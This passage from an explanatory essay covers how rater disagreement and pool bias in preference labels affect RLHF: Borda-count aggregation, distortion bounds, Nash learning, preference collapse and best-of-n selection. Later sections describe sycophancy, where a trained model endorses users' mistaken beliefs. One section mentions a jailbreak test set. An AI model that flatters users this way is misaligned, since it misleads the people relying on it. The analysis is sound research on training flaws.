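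The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues found that the revised preferences matched those of researchers from a different discussion pair no better, at 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for the 65 comparisons in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. The final benchmark has only 92 pairs of proposals, each chosen because one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these, the estimated human agreement is 77%, or 83% by a more conventional measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. The match with the 77% for InstructGPT's additional raters is a coincidence, since that rate comes from ordinary comparisons and this benchmark excludes most of the contested ones.

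Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the experts' disagreements by cause, based on transcripts of their discussions. They attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal, 9% to one not knowing the earlier research, and 6% to confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Only 21% came from researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, so differences in values accounted for perhaps a fifth of the disagreement in this group. Better information could in principle have settled much of the rest, although nobody can yet check a forecast about future AI systems.

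### When good answers become hard to tell apart

Better models could increase disagreement among raters even if no one's taste changes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two raters agree 79% of the time if one answer's score is 2 points higher, 61% if it is 1 point higher, and 50% if the scores are equal. When a weak model writes two answers to a question, one often contains an obvious mistake. A strong model may write two good answers, leaving raters to choose on tone, length or emphasis. If developers keep asking raters to compare answers from the same model, agreement could fall as the model improves.

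Some of the best evidence for this comes from Hwang and colleagues' study of AI-written research reports. Five experts, four with doctorates, ranked reports from six AI systems on scientific questions, taking 45 to 50 minutes over each set of three. They agreed on 55% of pairs overall, and also on 55% when comparing reports from the two best systems. They agreed on 73% when comparing reports from the best and worst systems.

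The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. Six systems make fifteen pairings, so the study's 600 comparisons average about forty per pairing, and chance could account for a good part of an 18-point gap. The overall agreement rate of 55% is low partly because a strict rule counts it as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and another picks a winner. A more lenient rule raises the rate to 83%, so the experts picked opposite winners much less often than the 55% suggests.

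Other datasets show the same pattern, but the size of the effect varies widely. In the *TASTE* data, agreement on pairs of proposals written for different prompts rose from 64% to 79% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The effect was much weaker in HelpSteer3, whose raters also record how strongly they prefer an answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when the other raters' preference was strong, one more rater in that dataset was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with them. A strong preference is also an imperfect sign of a large quality difference, since it may only mean that those raters had little doubt.

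The gap between experts and crowdworkers, by contrast, changed little. Jha divided the MultiPref comparisons into three groups by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. The two pools' labels differed on 48% of comparisons between closely matched models, 50% in the middle group and 51% between widely separated ones. (These shares are much higher than 23.6%, presumably because they include comparisons on which a pool was itself divided.) This is a rough test, because two models of very different quality can still write equally good answers to an easy question. But it gives no sign that the pools would differ more merely because models became more alike.

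More disagreement doesn't necessarily do more harm, either. If two answers are equally good for everybody, it hardly matters which one raters choose, but it does matter if they are equally good only on average because each suits different people. There is some evidence that this happens. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave far more weight to whether citations supported the claims. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in comparisons between models that reason before answering and models that do not. Agreement between raters was barely above chance. One rater favoured the reasoning models in 70–80% of comparisons on most qualities, while another preferred them overall in only 37%. Each rater's overall choices tracked a different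 mix of qualities, which suggests that the disagreement came more from differences in taste than from careless rating.

So even if raters' tastes never change, the amount of disagreement in the labels can rise as models improve. Developers can limit this by choosing pairs of answers that differ more, for example by including answers from a weaker model. But the more obvious the comparisons, the less a strong model would learn from the labels about the choices it faces.

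### Political lean in larger models

Pool bias is harder to track over time than disagreement because little is publicly known about the raters behind recent models. Some researchers have instead measured the political leanings of trained models.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models that other groups had trained on human preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements for the test, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean was stronger in larger models. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so comparing the three can't show that size caused the stronger lean.

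The second experiment controlled for this much better. Fulay and colleagues took models of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from one family, Pythia, and trained them to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and removed the few political items they found. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model size and dataset produced a reward model that leaned left. On the same training data, larger models usually leaned further left.

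Style might explain the lean. If false statements in the training data contained more words such as "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could penalise both. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets, a set of basic facts written by language models, but not clearly on the other three. The researchers leave the cause open. The reward models favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones on taxes.

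Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in chat models in *Large Means Left*. They asked seven open models to respond to the 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that helps German voters compare their views with those of the parties. They then placed each model on a scale from 100% left to 100% right, based on its agreement with the parties in parliament. The average position was 9% left of centre for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for larger ones.

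There are only seven models, and size is again mixed up with other differences. Both models above 32 billion parameters belong to Meta's Llama series, and both 32-billion models are designed to reason before answering. The most useful comparison is within Llama, where the large versions scored further left than the small ones in both generations. The newer generation also scored about 3 points further left than the older one. Changing the language of the questions had about as large an effect, moving the average model by 3.5 points.

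The scale needs careful reading because Exler and colleagues spaced the parties evenly in their seating order. This puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that agreed only with the Greens would score as perfectly centrist. The parliament that German voters elected in 2025 lies to the right of the scale's centre, so a model at 0% would still differ from the electorate. A lean counts as deviation only relative to the model's users or the public, so the same answers may fit one country well and another badly.

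The results from Martorell and colleagues and from Ren and colleagues, described earlier, don't support a general rule that bias grows with capability, though they concern biases other than left-right bias. The models that Fulay and Exler tested are also small or old by current standards, so extending their trend to the largest models of late 2026 would be risky.

### Fit with national values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that understand a language better also understand its speakers better, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Asking a model directly for its opinion can produce an agreeable answer rather than a typical one, so they asked it to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the replies. The prompt named no country, so only its language indicated whom to imagine. They then compared the share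 of imagined replies in favour of each position with the share of real people who held it in large international surveys of values.

Among Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with better language ability matched real opinion more closely in all four languages. Across three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, this was clearly true only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no significant relationship, and in Dutch the match got worse as language ability improved. A later version of the study added a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that language ability helps a weak model represent local opinion, but beyond some point other things matter more. The best correlations with real opinion were only about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match.

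Part of the difficulty is that models' answers are noisy. When the researchers repeated questions, the models' answers varied more than those from repeated samples of real survey respondents. A model's consistency predicted its fit with national values more strongly than its language ability did. Rystrøm and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, because a model that merely answers less randomly can appear to have learned more about a culture.

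They also checked whether the models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion, as one might expect if American companies had mostly hired American raters. Five of the six models were closer to American opinion in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. In Dutch, the bias was smaller in larger Gemma models, and in Danish it was smaller in later models, but it did not change significantly in Portuguese or English. The raters' nationality can't be the whole explanation, because the bias varied so much by language within the same models.

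### How much of a lean comes from raters

Before raters see any of its answers, a model is pretrained to predict a vast amount of text. From that text, it can learn which opinions tend to appear together and which appear alongside scientific facts. Later training to prefer true statements may then also raise the scores of political positions that the model associates with them. Fulay and colleagues mention knowledge from pretraining as a possible reason for the differences between topics. Their truthfulness experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole lean to raters' political tastes, because the training data labeled statements by whether they were true, not by whether raters preferred them.

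That doesn't rule out the raters as a cause, however. Fulay and colleagues also cite Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models tended to lean further right after pretraining alone and moved left after further training. Rater preferences could have caused that shift, but so could other parts of the later training, such as the example answers that developers write for models to imitate.

To separate the two sources, researchers could take one family of pretrained models in several sizes, have two different rater pools label the same answers, and train a copy of each model on each pool's labels. The two copies of each model would share their pretraining, so any consistent difference between them would come from the raters. Comparing that difference across sizes would show whether larger models absorb more, less, or the same amount of a pool's bias. None of the studies of political or national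 lean did this. They measured the lean of the finished product, and the raters' share of that lean is unknown.

### Flat, rising or unknown

| Quantity | As models become more capable | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' overall rate of agreement | Unknown | Studies use different raters, tasks and rules for ties |
| Disagreement over a model's own answers | Probably rises if the answers become closer in quality | Hwang and colleagues; Baig and colleagues |
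| Gap between expert and crowdworker labels | Unknown over time, but flat whether models are close or far apart | Jha |
| Raters' inconsistency with themselves | Probably flat where the task stays the same, but untested over time | Ghafouri and colleagues |
| Left lean in trained models | Rises with size in the small or older models tested | Fulay and colleagues; Exler and colleagues |
| Fit with national values | No consistent trend | Rystrøm and colleagues |
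| Gap between raters' preferences and users' | Unknown | Little public information about recent raters |

The first premise requires only that flaws in the labels don't shrink on their own, and none of these measurements contradicts it. The sharp improvements in agreement came from asking narrower questions or discarding contested cases, and people could have done either just as easily with a weak model. The premise is therefore reasonable for disagreement. For pool bias, it rests mostly on the lack of any reason for a better model to change who labels its answers.

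The rise in political lean concerns trained models rather than labels. In the truthfulness experiment, the lean usually grew with model size even though the training data stayed the same. The same labels may therefore affect the behaviour of larger models differently.

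## What is lost when disagreeing raters are merged into one score

Rater disagreement can do damage even when a reward model learns perfectly from the labels, so better models may not remove the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that standard preference learning, even with unlimited labels and a perfect fit, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that can put a less useful answer above a more useful one.

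### The vote inside a reward model

Raters' choices depend on information that the reward model is not given, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. The main example is the rater's identity, because developers pool labels anonymously. If a developer mixes datasets, the instructions each rater followed also become hidden context. Fitting one score per answer therefore merges many people's preferences, even if nobody has chosen a rule for merging them.

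Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rule is Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other candidate answers when a randomly chosen rater compares them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose the current scores imply that an answer should win 60% of its comparisons on average, but raters chose it 65% of the time. Raising its score improves the fit. The fit is best only when the implied and actual averages match for every answer. A higher score always implies a higher average, so the answers with higher actual averages get higher scores.

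The proof applies to a learner that can give any answer any score and has unlimited comparisons, so a better reward model comes closer to the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a different failure in reward models that calculate scores from a fixed list of features, with one set of weights for all comparisons. Such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong. A reward model that can score each answer freely avoids this mistake but still ranks by Borda count.

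Merging disagreeing raters into one score often does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's utilities, meaning how much each answer is worth to them, scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. The rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others, or matter far more to some people.

One of their examples has three options, which we can imagine as replies to a student who asks how to pay for college. A detailed plan has a value of 10 for 60% of students and 0 for the rest. A general checklist has a value of 3 for 90% of students and 1 for the rest, and a link to a website has a value of 2 for everyone.

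| Reply | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 6 | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Checklist | 2.8 | 40% and 90% | 65% |
| Link | 2 | 40% and 10% | 25% |

The plan has the highest average utility and a majority prefers it to each of the others, yet the checklist gets the top score because it beats the link so easily. Without the link, the plan would win by 60% to 40%. The ranking of two good answers can depend on whether a poor third one is included. Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect, which Halpern and colleagues expect to matter more as models write more fluent variants of the same answer.

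Some people defend Borda count because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants the plan to win can help it by voting for the link over the checklist, even if they prefer the checklist.

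### The Pell Grant example

The main example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper is a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. It asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out. That slightly improves the advice for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

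To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose 80% of raters lose 0.1 from seeing the information, because it wastes a moment of their time, and 20% gain 5. If everyone votes for what they prefer, 80% of the labels favour leaving it out. With only two options, Borda count is simply a majority vote, so the reward model gives the higher score to leaving it out. The average utility of showing the information would have been

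0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 5 = 0.92

and the chatbot's users lose that amount on average. Now suppose the grant becomes worth 50 to each low-income student instead of 5. The same people vote the same way, and the labels don't change at all, but the average loss is now

0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 50 = 9.92

The loss has grown almost elevenfold, although the flaw in the labels and the chatbot's behaviour haven't changed. In the product formula, only the stakes have risen. This could happen if the chatbot became more capable and students began to rely on it instead of a school counsellor. Training a better reward model on the same labels couldn't reveal the change, because both situations produce identical data.

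The example so far assumes that the 80–20 split matches the users, so the loss comes from disagreement alone. If half of the affected students were from low-income families, the company would also have pool bias, and with the original gain of 5, the average loss would be 2.45 instead of 0.92. A representative pool would then split evenly, so its labels would favor neither option, even though one is worth far more on average.

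Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by average utility. Their proof compares two populations choosing between an answer and an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, the answer is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations split 50–50, so any method must give both the same ranking. But the answer's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

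Calling the difference a loss assumes that average utility is the right thing to maximise. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports this assumption with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both make consistent choices under risk, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Not everyone accepts these conditions, or the idea that one person's gain can be measured against another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A fanatic might gain 50 units of utility from an answer that should not win. In the Pell Grant case, though, saving most users a moment's annoyance would justify the loss to the rest only under an unusual view of fairness.

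### What noisy choices reveal

The example also assumes that raters always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference. Raters with almost nothing at stake may instead choose almost at random, and a near-even split in their votes would indicate that their preference is weak. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities as the scores, the high-income raters vote to show the information 47.5% of the time and the low-income raters 99.3% of the time. Overall, 57.9% of the labels favour showing it, so the chatbot learns the better behaviour.

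So noise can make choice frequencies reflect the size of small differences fairly well, but they hardly reflect the size of large ones. If the gain rises from 5 to 50, the share of labels in favour moves only from 57.9% to 58.0%, because the low-income raters were already choosing the information almost every time.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility merging disagreeing raters into one score can lose. They measure the loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

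Each person's utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplied by β to get the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. This β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer and is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the penalty in RLHF. When β is small, choices are close to random, but the distance of their probabilities from 50% is almost proportional to the difference in utility. When β is large, people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, so their labels no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

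If each person gives only one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 once β is large. For RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit equal to the square of this expression. They also showed that its distortion can reach about β when β is large, twice the unavoidable minimum. The formulas give these values:

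| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can rule out | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues use the middle row as their example because it seems plausible that people would pick the worst answer over the best about 1% of the time. They consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case.

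### Why nobody can avoid the β/2 loss

The proof of the minimum uses a population whose labels are useless. In this example, β is 4.6 and there are hundreds of possible answers, one of which is special. 2.3% of people value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01.

When people compare the special answer with an ordinary one, the minority chooses the special answer 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 48.9% of the time, because the majority's utilities for the two answers differ by only 0.01. Across both groups, the special answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. Two ordinary answers also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. The labels therefore don't show which answer is special, and a method can only guess. Yet the special answer's average utility is about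 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of any other answer.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a better learner would help, because the labels contain nothing to learn. A second comparison from each person could help, because someone who chose the special answer once would be likely to choose it again, and a method could look for that pattern. But Gölz and colleagues show that the same minimum still applies to RLHF and to any other method that rarely picks an answer beaten by every rival in a majority vote. To do better, a method would sometimes have to choose an answer that a majority rejects, as in the Pell Grant case.

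### RLHF's worst case and a correction

In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, adding the drift penalty made RLHF look much worse. Its distortion could then grow exponentially with β, or without limit if developers chose the pairs for comparison in certain uneven ways. Their exponential example involves three answers. Most people like C best, get a little from A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority cares only about B. Nearly all the comparisons are against C. B beats C slightly more often than A does because the minority almost always vote for B, so B gets a higher score than A. This wouldn't matter if the starting model often wrote C, which scores highest. But the model almost never does, and the penalty prevents training from making C common. The policy therefore settles on B, which is worthless to nearly everyone.

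*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model writes. It studies a version of RLHF that limits how extreme scores can be. When the compared answers come from the starting model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as the unavoidable minimum does. When they don't, distortion also grows with the size of the mismatch, but moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the later one refines the earlier result more than it disputes it. The finding gives developers a reason to collect fresh comparisons for each new model instead of reusing those from an older one.

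In Gölz and colleagues' work, β describes how people choose, not what a model can do, but growing stakes could be interpreted as a growing β. If the real difference between the best and worst answers doubles while people remain equally prone to slips, rescaling utilities to the range from 0 to 1 doubles β. Once β is large, the unavoidable worst case then roughly doubles too. The bounds are worst cases over all possible populations, and real populations may come nowhere near them.

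Greater capability could also limit distortion. If even a model's worst candidate answer is worth at least 0.8 to everybody, distortion can't exceed 1.25. Because distortion is a ratio, it is closer to harm as a share of benefit than to total harm, so it can stay the same while total harm grows.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor affects how people judge the answer.

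They tested it on the comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 assistant project. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, so a reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which standard applied. The test used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), with one safe and one harmful answer in each pair. An ordinary reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

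The distributional models detected the mixture without being given any information about it. In one version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and bad by the other. With this method, the best version scored the harmful answer higher in only 13% of pairs. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. All of the improvement came from using the low end of the range, because with average scores the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32% of pairs, more often than the standard model did. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

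Caution suits a case where one of the two standards is safety, but it wouldn't necessarily lead a chatbot to include the Pell Grant information. If leaving it out counts as 0 for everyone, the worst result of showing it is the majority's loss of 0.1, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. A range of scores can show developers that people disagree, but the developers still have to decide what to do about it.

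### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' votes.

Nash learning can handle preferences that no single score can represent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example about paying for college, it would choose the detailed plan, which a majority prefers to either alternative.

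Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum of about β/2, whatever the starting model, the drift limit or the choice of pairs. No method has lower worst-case distortion, but Nash learning can still fail in an easy case. If 80% of labels oppose showing the Pell Grant information, Nash learning omits it, just as RLHF does.

### Recording who said what, and how much it matters

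The simplest remedy for the Pell Grant case is to record which raters come from low-income families and show the grant information only to users from such families. Everyone then gets what they prefer, and average utility rises to 1.0, slightly better than the 0.92 from showing it to everyone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of Nash learning that does this for many overlapping groups at once, using only one comparison from each person. If the members of a group share a favourite answer, and the drift limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership doesn't predict preferences, the old minimum of about β/2 remains.

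Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The learning method was trained only on simulated comparisons, and the ratings provided utilities for checking the results. For each method, they compared how the worst-served of six groups fared with how it would have fared under its best single policy, using a ratio in which higher is worse. The ratio averaged 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so for the worst-served group, training on everyone's pooled preferences was worse than no training. Ordinary Nash learning raised average utility across the whole population but made several groups worse off. Still, a ratio of 1.28 is far from catastrophic, although the theory puts no limit on the loss when raters always choose the coffee they rated higher, as these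 simulated raters did.

To serve groups differently, a developer must know which groups matter and which of them each user belongs to. Some users may not want a chatbot to know their family's income. Halpern and colleagues also point out that tailoring answers can narrow the information users see and reinforce what they already believe. They describe less intrusive options. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of people a population contains, and the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel.

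Developers could also ask raters how much an answer matters. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected more than 25,000 judgments from five raters, who stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% lower error than a model trained on ordinary choices.

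Whitfill and Slocum, though, wanted to help a developer decide which improvements matter most across many prompts, such as correcting dangerous medical advice rather than polishing the style of other answers. They say explicitly that they are not combining different people's preferences. Using money to do that would introduce its own bias, because a low-income student may be able to offer very little for life-changing information. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which reduces the effect of wealth but also removes real differences in how much people have at stake overall.

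*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation and Nash learning among the approaches that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but says that some of this work is not yet settled practice. All of these approaches require a decision by the developer, however capable the model is.

### What a capable model knows besides the labels

The main objection to these theorems is that they allow the learner to use only the comparisons. A capable language model has also been trained on text about college costs and what a grant means to a family that can't afford them. *variance of value*, a text on the online forum LessWrong, makes a point similar to Wentworth's, that models have already learned a great deal about what people value before RLHF begins. Such a model could tell apart situations that produce identical votes, and it might well have learned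 that the grant is worth 50 rather than 5.

There is a strong objection to the claim that the loss is unavoidable, since the two populations that split 50–50 can be told apart with more information about them. In the original Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to provoke harmful replies, while those in the other half were mostly innocent. The reward models inferred from the prompt which standard to apply, so the context was no longer hidden. To hide it again, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. A chatbot might similarly infer from a student's questions that the student has little money. Less context stays hidden as models get better at picking up such clues.

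The objection has less force against the Borda result, which depends more on what training rewards than on the model's knowledge. Suppose a reward model initially gives the Pell Grant information a high score because of outside knowledge about what the grant is worth. If 80% of the raters who compare the two answers prefer to leave the information out, the model fits their labels best when it scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 below the other. Knowledge of why the minority cares doesn't change that figure. Outside knowledge has the most influence where labels are scarce, and they usually are, since few pairs of answers get more than one or two. But where developers collect many labels on the same question, standard training pulls the score towards the majority's preference despite that knowledge.

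## What stronger optimisation does to a fixed flaw

After training a reward model, the developer chooses how strongly to optimise for its scores. Weakening the drift penalty or training for longer makes the policy favour high-scoring answers more. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect without any training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Stronger optimisation of any kind can make the same flaw in the scores more harmful, but how much more depends on the kind of flaw.

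### From 60–40 to 98–2

The calculation from the wedding example also works for a narrower split. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's best-fitting score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the starting model writes both equally often, the ideal trained policy writes them in the ratio

A : B = exp(ln 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With β at 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so A makes up 98% of the answers. The same calculation for other splits gives:

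| Penalty weight β | Raters split 51–49 | Raters split 60–40 | Raters split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% A | 60% A | 80% A |
| 0.5 | 52% A | 69% A | 94% A |
| 0.1 | 60% A | 98% A | 99.9999% A |
| 0.01 | 98% A | almost 100% A | almost 100% A |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, a preference held by a modest majority of raters becomes nearly unanimous in the model's output.

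Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, called the extreme case "preference collapse", in which minority preferences all but disappear. They showed that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They also found a second cause, the starting model. With β at 1, the policy matches the raters only if the starting model favours neither answer. If the starting model writes A nine times as often as B, the 60–40 split becomes 93–7. If it writes B nine times as often as A, then A, which most raters prefer, appears only 14% of the time.

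Xiao and colleagues tested two small open models and found that, of two random answers, one usually had a much higher starting probability than the other. This may overstate the problem because they compared exact wordings, and a long answer has a tiny probability compared with a short one even if the model is equally likely to express either opinion in some form. Later work still supports the main point. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the loss of variety follows from the training objective itself, whichever algorithm a developer uses.

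Whether the collapse does harm depends on why raters disagreed and how the model is used. If users have the same tastes as the raters and each receives one answer, a 60–40 policy gives 52% of them the answer they prefer, and a 98–2 policy gives about 60%. But the minority's chance of getting the answer they prefer falls from 40% to 2%. If the disagreement came from random slips, there is no minority to harm, and Slocum and colleagues note that the concentration then works like a majority vote that filters out mistakes. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain asks the model how many customers would like a vegan dish, and there turning 60–40 into 98–2 makes the estimate wrong.

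With pool bias, the harm is clearer. Suppose the raters favour A by 60–40 while the users favour B by 60–40. The table shows how many users get the answer they prefer:

| Penalty weight β | Representative pool | Biased pool | Cost of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4 points |
| 0.1 | 59.7% | 40.3% | 19 points |

The two pools are the same in both rows, but the loss from the bias is almost five times as large under the weaker penalty. Stronger optimisation helps users when the raters resemble them, but otherwise it hurts them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves a related result for scores that combine several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A policy trained with a weak enough penalty falls short under any other weighting of the criteria that would favour a different answer.

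### A taste for agreement

The same mechanism can amplify a systematic error. Suppose raters like being agreed with, and this adds 0.4 to the score of any answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief. If the starting model endorses such beliefs 10% of the time, the trained policy does so 14% of the time with β at 1 and 86% with the weaker penalty of β at 0.1. If the starting model does so only 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to only 5% with β at 0.1.

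*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives general conditions for this amplification. When optimisation is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. The size of the change depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of agreement, so a model that is already confident of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify. This is one way greater capability could limit the damage from flawed labels.

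The effect also need not grow steadily. As the penalty weakens, the outcome depends less on average scores and more on the few answers with the highest scores. If those answers differ from the average, the change can reverse direction. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing and correcting answers often scored differently, and the gap predicted which way the trained model's behaviour would move.

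### Picking the best of n

Selection can make a flaw more harmful even if raters all agree. Suppose every answer has a true quality and a scoring error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error is the same each time an answer is scored. The score is the sum of the quality and the error, and we pick the highest-scoring of n answers.

Let m(n) be the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. A perfect judge would pick an answer of quality m(n). The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 × m(n). Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score is quality and half is error:

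quality of the chosen answer = √2 × m(n) / 2 ≈ 0.71 × m(n)

The shortfall is the remaining 0.29 × m(n).

| Answers to choose from | Quality with a perfect judge | Quality when choosing by score | Shortfall | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 | 29% |

The loss from the flaw is the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the one a perfect judge would have picked. With more selection, this loss has doubled per use but remains the same share of the possible gain, so whether the harm has grown depends on which measure is used. Users are still better off, because the quality of the chosen answer has doubled too.

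Halving the error's standard deviation reduces the share lost from 29% to 11%. More labels will shrink error from random slips, but not error from rater-pool bias.

Pool bias matters when it favours some answers over others, because an error that raised every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose the error in scoring the tenants' letters comes entirely from raters liking deference too much. Selection then favours deference as strongly as quality, so the chosen letter is 1.09 standard deviations more deferential than average when n is 10, and 2.29 when n is 1,000.

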